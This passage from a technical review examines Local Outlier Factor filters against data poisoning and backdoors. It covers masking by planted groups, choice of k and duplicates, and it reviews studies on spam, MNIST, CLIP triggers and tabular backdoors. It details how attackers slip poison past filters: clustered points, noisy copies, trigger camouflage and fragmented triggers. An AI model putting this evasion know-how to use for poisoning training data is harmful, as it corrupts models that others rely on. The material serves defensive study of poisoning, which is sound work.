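For LOF, this is a strong reason to use trusted reference data. With the trusted cluster at 0, 1, 2 and 3, k = 2 and a cut-off of 1.5, the allowed region for that class runs from −1.5 to 4.5, and adding poison cannot widen it. The bound would then apply to a linear classifier if the defender can find the point in the region with the largest loss. This is easy with one feature but harder with many, where the region follows the irregular outline of the data. If LOF uses the suspect data as the reference, the attacker can change the region, most easily by adding several poison points close together.

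Attackers who plan for a filter can also do far more damage than those who ignore it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters, including the k-NN distance score but not LOF, that each removed 5% of every class. None of the older attacks they tested got past these filters. Their new attacks, using 3% poisoned data, raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

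Even a tight bound covers only the average error on clean data, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

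## Groups of attack points that hide one another

Masking occurs when outliers make one another look normal. LOF compares each point with its k nearest neighbours, so if an attacker plants more than k points close together, each planted point is compared only with other planted points. *A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data* (2019) cites Hadi (1992) for the term and Tang and colleagues (2002) for the finding that LOF misses outlying clusters if k is badly chosen.

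Malicious data often come in groups. *McCatch* (2024), which presents a detector for small groups of outliers, gives as examples frauds that exploit the same security hole and fake reviews written by bots. In *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a botnet whose infected devices communicate in similar ways, so each one looks normal beside the others. Koh and colleagues found that coordinated poisoned points can get past common filters, but they did not test LOF.

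### Three planted points

Suppose the clean points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, as before, and an attacker plants three points at 7, 8 and 9.

| k | LOF at 7 | LOF at 8 | LOF at 9 | Highest LOF of a clean point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.33 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

With k = 2, the neighbours of each planted point are the other two, so the clean data do not affect its score. The scores would be the same if the group were at 700, 701 and 702. The point at 8 scores 1.33 only because it lies between the other two, and any isolated row of three evenly spaced points would get the same scores.

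With k = 3, each planted point's neighbours include one point from outside the group, the clean point at 3. All three planted points now rank above every clean point, although scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5 would still not flag them. With k = 4, the clean points' neighbours also include a point from outside their own cluster, and the contrast disappears. Therefore, k must be at least as large as the planted group but smaller than the nearby clean cluster to expose the group.

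The group does not have to be tight. Four planted points at 10, 12, 14 and 16 are twice as far apart as the clean points, but they all have a LOF of exactly 1 with k = 2 because their spacing is even. The k-NN distance score would give the points at 10 and 16 higher scores than any clean point.

A group can also hide outliers that do not belong to it because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it supplies neighbours to any scattered outlier nearby. With k = 2, a single planted point at 12 scores 6.3 when the clean cluster is the only other data, but 2.0 when the group at 7, 8 and 9 is also present. An attacker could therefore use harmless points to hide a harmful one.

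### How large k has to be

*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* derives a rule for k under simplified conditions. It assumes m outliers and a larger number of clean points, with an average distance between points that is the same within each set and greater between the two sets. According to Lemma 1, if k is at most m, every point has an expected score of about 1. If k is greater than m but smaller than the number of clean points, the expected score is still about 1 for clean points but higher for outliers. Lemma 2 extends this to several groups of outliers, where k must exceed the size of the largest group.

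Strictly, k = m is enough, because each member of the group has only m − 1 other members as possible neighbours. With this correction, the expected score of a group member is

LOF ≈ q + (1 − q) · Δ/c, where q = (m − 1)/k

Here q is the share of a member's neighbours that come from its own group. In the example above with k = 3, q is 2/3, Δ is 5 and c is 7/3, the average reachability distance of the clean point at 3 from its neighbours. The formula gives 1.38, which is the exact score.

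The spacing inside the group does not appear in this formula. Once k reaches m, the k-distance of every member extends to the clean data, so the reachability distance replaces the short distances within the group with long ones. SLOF does not make this replacement and does worse. With k = 3, it gives the planted points at 7 and 8 scores of 0.93 and 1.25, below the 1.33 it gives the clean points at 0 and 3.

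A k that only just reaches m raises the group's scores only slightly. Suppose 100 planted points lie three times as far from the clean data as clean points lie from one another. Their score is 1.02 with k = 100, 1.35 with k = 120 and 2.18 with k = 240. The example *plot outlier detection bench* in the scikit-learn documentation sets k to the expected number of anomalies, which is the smallest value that could work if all the anomalies belong to one group. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) also interprets k as an upper limit on the size of an outlying group, in a different neighbour-based detector called stray.

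The simulations in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* fit this pattern. They used two populations of 1,000 points with 15 features, and 100 points in each population were clustered outliers. When the outliers lay 3 standard deviations from the clean mean in the five relevant features, the best k was 240, although the largest group had only 100 members. When the distance was 10 standard deviations, the best k was 120. The researchers needed the labels to find these values.

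Sparse clean data make a group harder to detect, because c grows while Δ stays the same. When the researchers deleted up to 80% of one population at random, LOF flagged a smaller share of that population. An attacker can exploit this by placing a group next to a loose cluster.

The lemmas assume uniform distances, which the researchers concede are rare in real data. Lemma 2 can also fail when planted groups lie near each other. In the LOF paper's example with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points, the cluster of 35 became outlying only when k reached 45, the combined size of the two smaller clusters. The size of the largest group therefore determines k only if the points nearest to each group are clean. Otherwise, k has to match the total size of the groups that lie near each other.

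### Genuine groups that a large k flags

The formula also applies to small groups of genuine examples, such as the few emails in a data set that are written in a minority language. The table below compares a group of 100 planted points with a group of 30 genuine ones. Both groups have Δ/c = 3 and a much larger clean cluster nearby.

| k | Score of the 100 planted points | Score of the 30 genuine points |
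| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2.42 |
| 240 | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.80 | 2.94 |

At every k that exposes the planted group, the genuine group scores higher. A filter that removes a fixed share of the data will therefore remove the genuine examples first. With k = 50, it would remove them and keep all the poison. Taking the maximum score over a range of k does not help, because the genuine group also has the higher maximum. Proposition 3 in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* makes the same point for a population of many small groups. If the genuine groups are smaller than the groups of outliers and both are smaller than k, the genuine members score higher.

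The researchers tested this by taking between 5% and 40% of one population's members and replacing some of their feature values with values typical of the other population. They changed only features unrelated to being an outlier. This split the population into many small groups. With k = 240, LOF wrongly flagged more of these groups as their number grew. Past a certain level, it flagged nobody in the other population, even though that population still contained outliers. An isolation forest, which separates points by random cuts on single features, was less affected because some of its cuts fell on the features that identified outliers.

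These results come from simulated data with simple distributions, so they do not show how often a filter would harm real minority groups. But the cause is the same in real data, since LOF does not take into account who supplied a group. If the cluster of 35 in the LOF paper were poison and the cluster of 10 genuine, a filter with any k from 10 to 35 would flag the genuine points and keep the poison.

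A large k also takes more memory. If an attacker might have planted 3% of a data set of 100,000 in one place, k has to be at least 3,000, and the table of neighbour distances grows from 2 million entries at k = 20 to 300 million. A class with fewer than 3,000 clean examples could not be scored separately with this k, because its clean points would have fewer neighbours of their own kind than the planted points would.

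A reviewer can judge a group faster than the same number of scattered outliers, since a few members usually show what the rest are like. When k is large, it makes sense to sort the flagged examples into groups and read a few from each before deleting any.

### Exact and near copies

The easiest way for an attacker to build a group is to submit the same example many times. A point with at least k exact copies has an infinite lrd. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest using the k-distinct-distance, which extends the neighbourhood until it contains at least k points with different coordinates.

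Requiring a point's neighbourhood to include k locations other than its own makes the density of duplicated points finite. It does not prevent masking, because the copies still belong to the neighbourhood. Suppose the clean points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2. A single planted point at 7 scores 3. If the attacker plants five copies there, each scores 1.74, and if there are 50 copies, each scores 1.09. Deleting all but one copy before scoring works better, because the remaining one scores 3 however many there were.

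Software handles copies in different ways. *Local Outlier Factor Score*, Hahsler's manual page for the LOF function in the R package dbscan, explains that the function gives a score of 1 to any point with more than minPts copies. The reasoning is that so many points in one place are dense enough not to be outliers. That may be sensible for ordinary data, but it lets an attacker pass the filter by submitting enough copies. The function counts the point itself in minPts, so minPts = 21 corresponds to k = 20.

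In scikit-learn, copies can make genuine examples look like outliers. *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples* (HenriqueProj, 2024), a proposed change to the library, reports that a value repeated more than k times gets a density of ten billion. Ordinary points near that value then look like extreme outliers. If k = 2 and an attacker plants three copies at 3.5, for example, the copies score 1, but the genuine point at 3 scores about 5 billion. An attacker could use this to make a filter delete chosen genuine examples. The proposal would raise k to one more than the number of times the most frequent value occurs, which would let the attacker choose k.

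A user should therefore remove exact copies before scoring, whichever program does the calculation. If the one copy that was kept passes the filter, the user must then decide how many of the others to put back. Some repeats are genuine, especially in data with only a few yes/no features, but restoring every copy also restores the full weight of any poison that passed.

Adding a little random noise to each copy defeats this check. The points become near-copies, like the ransomware samples that attackers sent to VirusTotal, and LOF scores them as it would any other group. Merging all examples that lie within a small distance of each other also catches near-copies, but an attacker who knows the distance can space the points slightly farther apart.

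### Trusted reference data

Scoring against trusted data prevents this kind of masking, however many points the attacker plants, because a new example's neighbours are all trusted examples. It also avoids much of the harm to small genuine groups, because k no longer has to match the size of an attack and can stay at about 20. A genuine group then gets ordinary scores if it has more than 20 examples in the trusted data, while a planted group gets high scores if it lies far enough from the trusted examples. With suspect data alone, no choice of k can separate a planted group from a genuine one if they have the same size and spacing and lie equally far from the main cluster.

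Masking can still occur if poison gets into the trusted data. If k + 1 poison points lie close together there, any new poison point among them has only poison neighbours and scores about 1. When k is 20, this takes 21 poison points, about 0.2% of a trusted set of 10,000. A small k therefore makes the filter more sensitive to mistakes in checking the trusted data. To reduce this risk, a user can first score the trusted data against themselves with several larger values of k and inspect any group that stands out.

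### Random reference subsets

A user who has no trusted data can score each example against a random subset of the suspect data, leaving out the example itself. The subset will usually contain few or no members of a small group. If 50 of 100,000 examples are planted, a subset of 1,000 contains 0.5 of them on average, and about 60% of subsets contain none. With k = 20, nearly all of a planted point's neighbours come from outside its group, so its score is close to what it would be if the attacker had planted it alone.

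Subsampling fails if the group is large. With k = 20 and a subset of 1,000, if 5% of the data are planted, the subset contains 50 planted examples on average and almost always more than 20, so they still hide one another. In general, a group can hide completely if its share of the data is larger than about k divided by the size of the subset, which is 2% in this case. Reducing the subset to 200 raises the limit to 10%, and the subset then contains only about 10 members of the 5% group.

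The limit of 2% is the same as for k = 2,000 on the full data, so a random subset gives the effect of a large k with less computation. Comparing 100,000 examples with 1,000 requires 100 million distances, while comparing every pair requires about 5 billion. But a subset also has the drawbacks of a large k. Sampling breaks up a genuine group of 50 just as it does a planted one, so both get high scores.

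A subset also loses local detail. In data with two intrinsic dimensions, keeping one point in 100 makes the gaps between neighbours about ten times wider. An outlier close to a dense cluster, such as o2 in the 502-point drawing, may then look ordinary. Since the scores also depend on which examples the subset contains, averaging them over several subsets is safer. Scoring data in minibatches, as in one test on CLIP data, breaks up groups in a similar way.

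### Methods that score whole groups

Some detectors try to identify outlying groups directly. Tang and colleagues designed one of them, the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF), to address masking. According to *A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data*, COF compares a point's average chaining distance, measured along a chain of neighbours, with that of its neighbours. This helps to find points that depart from a connected pattern, such as a line. But COF also considers only a limited number of neighbours, so a sufficiently large and even group can still supply all the neighbours of a point within it.

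Zhang and colleagues divide the data into small sets, using pairs of points that appear in each other's neighbour lists. They score each point within its set, score each set by how strongly it is linked to other sets, and combine the two scores. A planted group with few links to the rest of the data gets a high score even if its members look normal beside one another. The method did better than its competitors on 32 benchmark data sets. *McCatch* also ranks single outliers and small groups in one list.

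These methods are useful when an attacker can plant more than k points but only a small fraction of the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that an outlying group consists of fewer sets than a normal cluster and has few links to other sets. An attacker who can add enough points to form a large cluster, or a chain connecting the group to the clean data, may still escape detection. A small group of genuine points with few links to the rest would also get a high score, as it does from LOF with a large k.

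## Results of LOF on poisoned data sets

In 2018, Paudice and colleagues tested LOF as a filter against optimized attacks on linear classifiers. It stopped one attack completely and limited another, though simpler distance scores did about as well. Later researchers applied simplified LOF (SLOF) to millions of captioned web images, and it gave most planted images higher outlier scores than nearly all the clean ones. In both studies, the poison lay far from the clean data, but other attacks have kept it closer.

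### Spam and handwritten digits

Paudice and colleagues used two data sets. The first, Spambase, describes emails by the words they contain. The researchers kept 54 features, reduced each to whether a word occurs, and deleted duplicates, which left 2,443 good emails and 1,657 spam emails. The second consists of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with 784 pixel values per picture.

Each data set was split at random ten times. In each Spambase split, 200 emails were used to train the classifier, another 200 served as trusted data for the filter, the attacker used 400 to measure the damage, and the rest were used for testing. For MNIST, the first three groups had 800, 800 and 1,000 digits. The attacker knew the classifier and its training data but did not account for any filter. A poison level of 20% means 40 points added to the 200 emails, or 160 added to the 800 digits.

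The filter scored each example against the trusted data for its class and used a percentile of the trusted scores as the cut-off. Besides LOF with k = 5, the researchers tried the k-NN distance score, two faster versions of it that use random samples, and a one-class SVM, which here separates the trusted data from the origin with a flat surface. The table gives average error rates on the test examples.

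| Filter and percentile | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| LOF, 99th | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| LOF, 95th | 11.5% | 11.5% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| LOF, 90th | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.9% | 15.5% |
| k-NN distance, 99th | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| k-NN distance, 90th | 11.7% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 7.9% |
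| One-class SVM, 99th | 11.4% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 7.8% |

On Spambase, LOF at the 99th percentile gave the lowest error of any filter. Its error was the same at every poison level from 0% to 20%, so LOF probably removed all the poison points. The k-NN distance score probably did too. LOF's lead of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the standard deviation across the splits (about 1 point), so the result does not show that comparing densities helped.

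On MNIST, every filter slowed the growth of the error, but none brought it back to its level on clean data. As the poison level rose from 5% to 20%, the error rose from 8.7% to 39.1% without a filter, but only from 6.6% to 7.9% with LOF at the 99th percentile.

Paudice and colleagues call LOF the worst of the filters on MNIST and suggest that density is hard to estimate with so many features. At the 99th percentile, the evidence that LOF is the worst is weak. Its error of 7.9% was 0.9 points above that of the k-NN distance score, but the standard deviation of LOF's error was 2.2 points, and the one-class SVM did no better than LOF. The gap is much wider at the 90th percentile, where LOF's error was 15.5%. Against 5% poison, LOF at the 90th percentile did not reduce the error, which was 8.8% compared with 8.7% for no filter.

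The stricter cut-off, at the 90th percentile, made LOF worse. It removes everything that the 99th percentile removes and more, so it cannot let more poison through. The additional error must therefore come from the clean digits it deletes. Deleting them raised the error by less than 1 point without poison but by almost 8 points with 20% poison, probably because those digits had been counteracting the poison that got past the filter. The standard deviation of 12.3 points also suggests that the filter failed badly in a few splits. For example, an error of 50% in one split and about 12% in the other nine would produce nearly the same average and standard deviation.

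The choice of k may have put LOF at a disadvantage. Paudice and colleagues write that they used the values recommended in the paper on each method, but Breunig and colleagues recommend a range that starts at 10 or more. The relative error of a density estimate is typically about 1/√k, which is 45% for 5 neighbours and 22% for 20. A small k usually also makes it easier for poison points to mask one another, but not here, because all the neighbours were trusted points. A larger k might have helped on MNIST, but the experiment used only one value.

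The trusted sets were small too. A Spambase split contained about 80 trusted spam emails, so the 99th-percentile cut-off was practically the highest score among them, and one odd email could shift it. An MNIST split had about 400 trusted examples of each digit, so about four scores were above the cut-off.

### Flipped labels

Paudice and colleagues also tested label flipping, using one of the faster distance scores instead of LOF. This score measures how far an example is from the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted examples with the same label.

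On Spambase, flipping random labels at a level of 20% raised the error from 11.2% to 18.0%. The filter reduced it to 14.9%, removing a little under half of the increase. Against the optimized attack at the same level, the filter reduced the error from 19.5% to 11.6%, removing about 95% of the increase. Flipping the labels that would most mislead the classifier was easier to counter on MNIST, but the filter had only a limited effect against it on Spambase.

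The crude attack was the more harmful of the two on Spambase when the filter was in place. LOF might have done better or worse than this distance score, but it is also weak where the classes overlap.

### Why triggered images stand out in CLIP

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested filters on a much larger scale. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and farther from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

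The researchers trained CLIP on CC3M, a public collection of roughly 3 million web images with captions. They could obtain only 2.3 million of the image-caption pairs because many links had expired. In their basic attack, they pasted a 16-by-16 patch of black and white pixels onto some images and replaced the captions with ones about bananas. After they poisoned 0.01% of the data, or about 230 pairs, the model classified all test images with the patch as bananas.

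Such an attack may be cheap. Collections of this kind often store only links, so anyone who buys an expired web domain can change the images linked from it. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2024) that controlling 0.01% of a web-scale data set this way could cost $10, while 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

During training, the model learns that the patch strongly predicts a caption about bananas, so it gives all the patched images similar embeddings, far from those of clean images. The patched images form a tight group of more than 200. LOF with a small k would miss this group if it searched the whole data set.

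Huang and colleagues avoid this by using random batches of 2,048 pairs as reference subsets. At a poison level of 0.01%, about four batches in five contain no poisoned pair, so nearly all of a patched image's neighbours are clean and far away. The sparse surroundings the paper reports are therefore partly a result of the sampling.

Sampling matters a lot for one of the attacks, which pairs a single image with many different banana captions, so the data set contains about 230 copies of that image. In a search of the whole data set, the copies would keep one another from standing out as outliers, but with random batches, SLOF detected them almost perfectly.

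### The detection procedure

The procedure needs no labels, trusted data or knowledge of the trigger:

1. Train a CLIP model in the usual way on the whole suspect data set.
2. Compute the embedding of the image to be tested. It has 1,024 numbers if the image network is a ResNet-50, an older design, and 512 if it is a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.
3. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the embeddings of both the images and the captions. These are the reference data.
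4. Find the image's 16 nearest neighbours among them and compute its score.
5. After scoring every image, remove those with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Huang and colleagues compared four scores in step 4: the k-NN distance score, SLOF, DAO (which corrects SLOF for the local intrinsic dimension) and the local intrinsic dimension itself. They did not test the original LOF because it needs more levels of neighbour searches. CLIP data have no class labels, so they pooled all the data for scoring.

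Training the network on poisoned data helps the defender here, because the network learns to respond to the trigger and so moves the triggered images away from the others.

### Detection scores

The researchers tried ten attacks with each network. Besides the patch, the triggers included a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, a photo filter, a slight warping and a regular pattern. In a clean-label version, they pasted the patch only onto images whose captions already mentioned bananas. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of clean images a user would lose by setting the SLOF cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the triggered ones.

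| Attack and network | Poison level | Attack success | AUC, k-NN distance | AUC, SLOF | Clean images lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.25% |
| Clean-label patch, ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95% | 0.968 | 0.971 | 11% |
| Hello Kitty, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 76% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.03% |
| Three triggers with different targets, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 75% | 0.985 | 0.987 | 4% |
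| Patch, ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.985 | 0.964 | 23% |
| Clean-label patch, ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 19% | 0.692 | 0.715 | 79% |
| Hello Kitty, ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 96% | 0.997 | 0.884 | 63% |
| Three triggers with different targets, ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 36% | 0.783 | 0.862 | 56% |

With the ResNet-50, SLOF had an AUC of at least 0.97 against every attack. The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect, presumably because its images already showed bananas or something related and kept their original captions, so their embeddings stayed closer to those of similar clean images. On CC12M, a larger collection, SLOF's AUC against this attack was 0.897.

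Comparing an image with its neighbours added little to the k-NN distance score. With the ResNet-50, SLOF matched or beat that score in all ten attacks, but never by more than 0.004. With the vision transformer, each did better in five attacks. DAO did about as well as SLOF with the ResNet-50 and usually slightly worse with the transformer. An isolation forest, which is not a local method, reached at least 0.94 with the ResNet-50.

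The Hello Kitty attack on the transformer shows how a local comparison can worsen detection. The k-NN distance score detected the attack almost perfectly, and catching 95% of the triggered images would have meant wrongly flagging only 0.07% of the clean ones. With SLOF, that figure would have been 63%, so the triggered images' neighbours must also have had large k-distances. A batch contained only about two triggered images, too few to mask one another. They probably lay next to a region where the clean data are also sparse, which is where a poison point can lie farthest from its neighbours without LOF or SLOF flagging it.

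Some of the weak results matter less than they appear to. The clean-label attack on the transformer succeeded on only 19% of test pictures, and a network that has not learned a trigger is unlikely to give triggered images unusual embeddings. This is only part of the explanation, because SLOF detected the warping trigger on the transformer with an AUC of 0.966 even though that attack succeeded just 12% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to filter the data, whatever network the user then trains.

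Methods designed to find backdoors were less reliable. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output. It nearly matched SLOF against several attacks on the ResNet-50, but its AUC fell to 0.487 on the clean-label attack, which is no better than guessing. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for examples that the network learns unusually well, and its AUC never exceeded 0.64 on the ResNet-50.

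### Higher poison levels

Huang and colleagues also tested larger attacks, using the patch and the ResNet-50.

| Poison level | k | Triggered images per batch | AUC, k-NN distance | AUC, SLOF | AUC, local intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 16 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 16 | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 16 | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
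| 10% | 16 | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With 10% of the data poisoned, SLOF with k = 16 did only slightly better than guessing. Raising k to 256, more than the expected number of triggered images in a batch, restored almost perfect detection. This agrees with the rule that k has to match the size of the planted group.

SLOF with k = 16 still worked when poisoned examples made up 5% of the data. This is surprising because, with batches of this size, a tight group should be able to escape detection completely once it exceeds about 0.8% of the data. One possible reason is that the reference data also included captions, some of which may have been closer to a triggered image than other triggered images were. That image's nearest neighbours would then not all have been other triggered images.

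The local intrinsic dimension failed because a triggered image's estimate depends on how many other triggered images are in the batch. If there are almost none, its neighbours are all about equally far away and the estimate is high. If there are a few, some neighbours are much closer than the rest and the estimate drops. Removing the images with the highest dimension would catch the poison at a poison level of 0.01% but keep nearly all of it at 1%, so a user would have to know the poison level to tell which end of the ranking to remove.

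Huang and colleagues consider poison levels above 5% highly unlikely for web data because of the cost, and recommend k = 16. They say k = 256 would also work as a default, since detection was stable between these values at low poison levels. Given the results at 10% poisoning, k = 256 is the safer choice for anyone who can't rule out a large attack.

### Clean images lost, retraining and cost

Even with an AUC of 0.999, most of the removed images can be clean. At a poison level of 0.01%, a cut-off that catches 95% of the 230 patched images also removes 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,700, so only one removed image in 27 is poisoned. For the clean-label attack, the same calculation gives about 1,500 poisoned images among 260,000 removed, or one in 170. That is too many to check by hand, so the filter is useful only if the model performs well without the clean images the filter removes.

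The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet-50 model from scratch. After that, the patch, the clean-label attack and the copied image never succeeded, and most of the others succeeded less than 1% of the time. The photo filter still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the combination of three triggers and targets succeeded 15% of the time. Removing 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack.

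Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. It fell from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch attack, and changes for the other attacks ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 0.5. An accuracy of 17% is low even for a test with 1,000 classes, because the training set was small for CLIP. A stronger model might lose more accuracy. Average accuracy across all classes is also a poor measure of performance on rare kinds of image, which an outlier filter is most likely to remove.

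Scoring the 2.3 million images took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude training the first model. The researchers estimate that this training takes about 100 processor-hours and that retraining on the filtered data takes about as long. The filter accounts for roughly one processor-hour out of 200, but using it doubles the processor time needed to produce a model unless a trained one already exists.

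### Suspicious images in public data

Huang and colleagues also applied DAO to the original CC3M data, without added poison, and looked at the images with the highest scores. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. The placeholders were still paired with the captions of the missing images, so they could only have taught the model false associations. This may explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

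They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These make up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share that sufficed for the patch attack. The researchers suspected that the cakes acted as a trigger by accident. They searched for a pattern that would make their model match any picture to the cake caption, and found one that worked on 92% of test pictures. A similar search on a public OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M collection, found a pattern that worked on 99%.

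Such a pattern might exist for any caption, so the researchers repeated the search twice for a caption about great white sharks. The resulting patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of the pictures. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches started from random values. The cakes probably act as a trigger, but nothing suggests that anyone planted them. Images with high LOF scores can therefore be worth removing even from unpoisoned data.

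### Backdoors in tables of data

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents a backdoor attack on tables in which each row describes a person or an object with a mix of numbers and categories. Categories make it harder to design a trigger, because adding a small change to "married" does not produce a valid entry. The attack therefore turns each category into a number based on how often it occurs, with 0 for the most common value and numbers close to 1 for rare ones. It then searches for a single list of changes, δ, to add to any row. After adding δ, it limits every feature to its usual range and turns the numbers that stand for categories back into valid categories.

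To find δ, the attack minimizes

−log(confidence in the target class) + 0.1 · (total distance from typical values) + 0.1 · (total squared distance from typical values)

where the typical value of a feature is its most common one. The first term makes the trigger effective. The other two pull the changed rows towards ordinary data, so the attack has a form of camouflage built in.

When 2% of the rows in a census data set were poisoned, the backdoor succeeded on 93% to nearly 100% of triggered rows, depending on the model. Google's commercial AutoML service also trained on poisoned versions of five data sets without giving a warning, and the backdoor worked at least 97% of the time.

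Tajalli and colleagues ran two general outlier detectors on the census data and on a data set about forest cover. One of them, the isolation forest, flagged 520 rows in the census data and 9,296 in the forest-cover data. These counts matched the number of poisoned rows in each data set, but none of the flagged rows was poisoned. Choosing the same number of rows at random would have caught about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest-cover data. The isolation forest must therefore have rated poisoned rows as more ordinary than clean ones, which is to be expected when an attack pulls rows towards the most common values.

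DBSCAN did little better. It flagged 56% of the clean rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones in the census data, and 14% of the clean rows and 23% of the poisoned ones in the forest data. (The paper gives an F1 score of 0.0143 for the forest data, but its counts yield about 0.057, which is still very low.) DBSCAN's settings were unsuitable for the census data, since it treated more than half of the clean rows as noise, so that result is weak evidence about density-based methods in general.

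Tajalli and colleagues did not test LOF, and it is hard to predict how well it would detect the attack. The attack's changes could push many rows to the same limits, creating a large group whose members would make one another look normal unless the filter used trusted reference data. Scoring each class separately might expose the poisoned rows, but the attack also moves them towards what is typical of the target class according to the model.

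### Why some attacks escape

In the experiments where filters worked well, the attacker's method separated the poison from the clean data. Against linear classifiers, points farther out do more damage. In CLIP, training on a strong and consistent trigger groups the triggered images in their own region. CatBack, by contrast, penalizes unusual values, and both detectors that Tajalli and colleagues tried against it failed.

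Huang and colleagues tested one attack designed to avoid detection. It adds the SLOF scores of the triggered images to the training loss, so that the network learns to make those images look ordinary. Detection improved slightly, from an AUC of 0.999 to 1.000. They explain that lowering an image's score in one random batch does not lower it in all the others. But the test assumes the attacker controls the training, which they call unrealistic for someone who can only plant data. It does not show what an attacker could achieve by choosing the images and captions differently.

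*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two tricks for attacking ordinary image classifiers that require control over only the data. The attacker can add some triggered images with their correct labels, so that the network relies less on the trigger, and can show only parts of the trigger during training, saving the complete one for the attack. Both tricks weaken the signal that would otherwise separate triggered images from clean ones. When an attack on CIFAR-10 combined them, a detector called SCAn, which examines how the embeddings in each class are distributed, caught none of the 1,000 triggered images in the test. LOF on the same embeddings would probably have performed poorly too, since the attack aims to mix triggered and clean examples.

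Mo and colleagues still detected most of these images by using more information than a single embedding contains. At each layer of the network, their method ranks all the reference examples by their distance from an image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A triggered image often starts out closer to examples of its true class and moves close to the target class only in later layers. A separate outlier detector for each class, fitted to about 200 clean examples, then flags unusual sequences of ranks. The method detected about 93% of the triggered images in this attack, and 94% of the images it flagged were triggered.

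Half of the test images were triggered, so the second figure is better than it would be in practice. The detector also flagged about 6% of the clean images. If only 1% of the images were triggered, about 14% of the flagged images would be triggered.

The same experiments support class-wise scoring. Detection was most accurate when all the reference examples came from the class the network predicted. Adding examples from one unrelated class caused the largest drop in accuracy, and each further class reduced it a little more. A triggered image can pass as clean by resembling examples from any class in the reference data, so limiting the data to the predicted class makes the image easier to detect. These detectors used principal components instead of LOF, but the same reasoning applies to LOF wherever the data have labels.

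## Checking whether an LOF filter has worked

If a filter's cut-off is a percentile or a fixed share, it removes examples even when nobody has attacked the data, so the number removed does not show whether it worked. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poison points and the filter removes 1,000 examples, 60 of them poison. It has discarded 940 clean examples and left 40 poison points in the data.

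The filter removed 1,000 examples, of which 6% were poison. Removing 1,000 at random would have caught about one poison point, so the filter did 60 times better than chance. It also classified 99.02% of all examples correctly, but that figure means little because a filter that removed nothing would be right about 99.9% of them. The number of poison points left and the number of clean examples lost are better measures. On real data the user knows neither and has to estimate both.

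### Planting known poison

The first check is to add poison to a copy of the data, run the filter exactly as it was run on the real data, and count how much of the poison it removes. Repeating this with different kinds of poison exposes different faults in the filter.

| Planted poison | How to make it | Failure it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lone points | Move single examples far from the clean data, each in a different direction | Bad feature scaling, a reversed score, a cut-off too high for the number of dimensions |
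| Groups | Make near-copies of one example, in groups of 5, 20, 50 and 200 | Masking, because k or the reference data do not suit the size of the group |
| Edge points | Move genuine examples outwards in small steps | How far out an attacker can go before the filter reacts |
| Wrong labels | Flip the labels of random examples, then of examples deep inside another class | Pooled scoring, or classes that overlap |
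| Triggers | Put a pattern on some examples and change their labels | Features or an embedding that do not register the pattern |

Planted lone points and planted groups need separate copies of the data, since a group can hide nearby lone points from the filter. If the embedding comes from a network trained on the suspect data, the user also has to retrain that network with the planted triggers included, or the test may make the filter look worse than it is.

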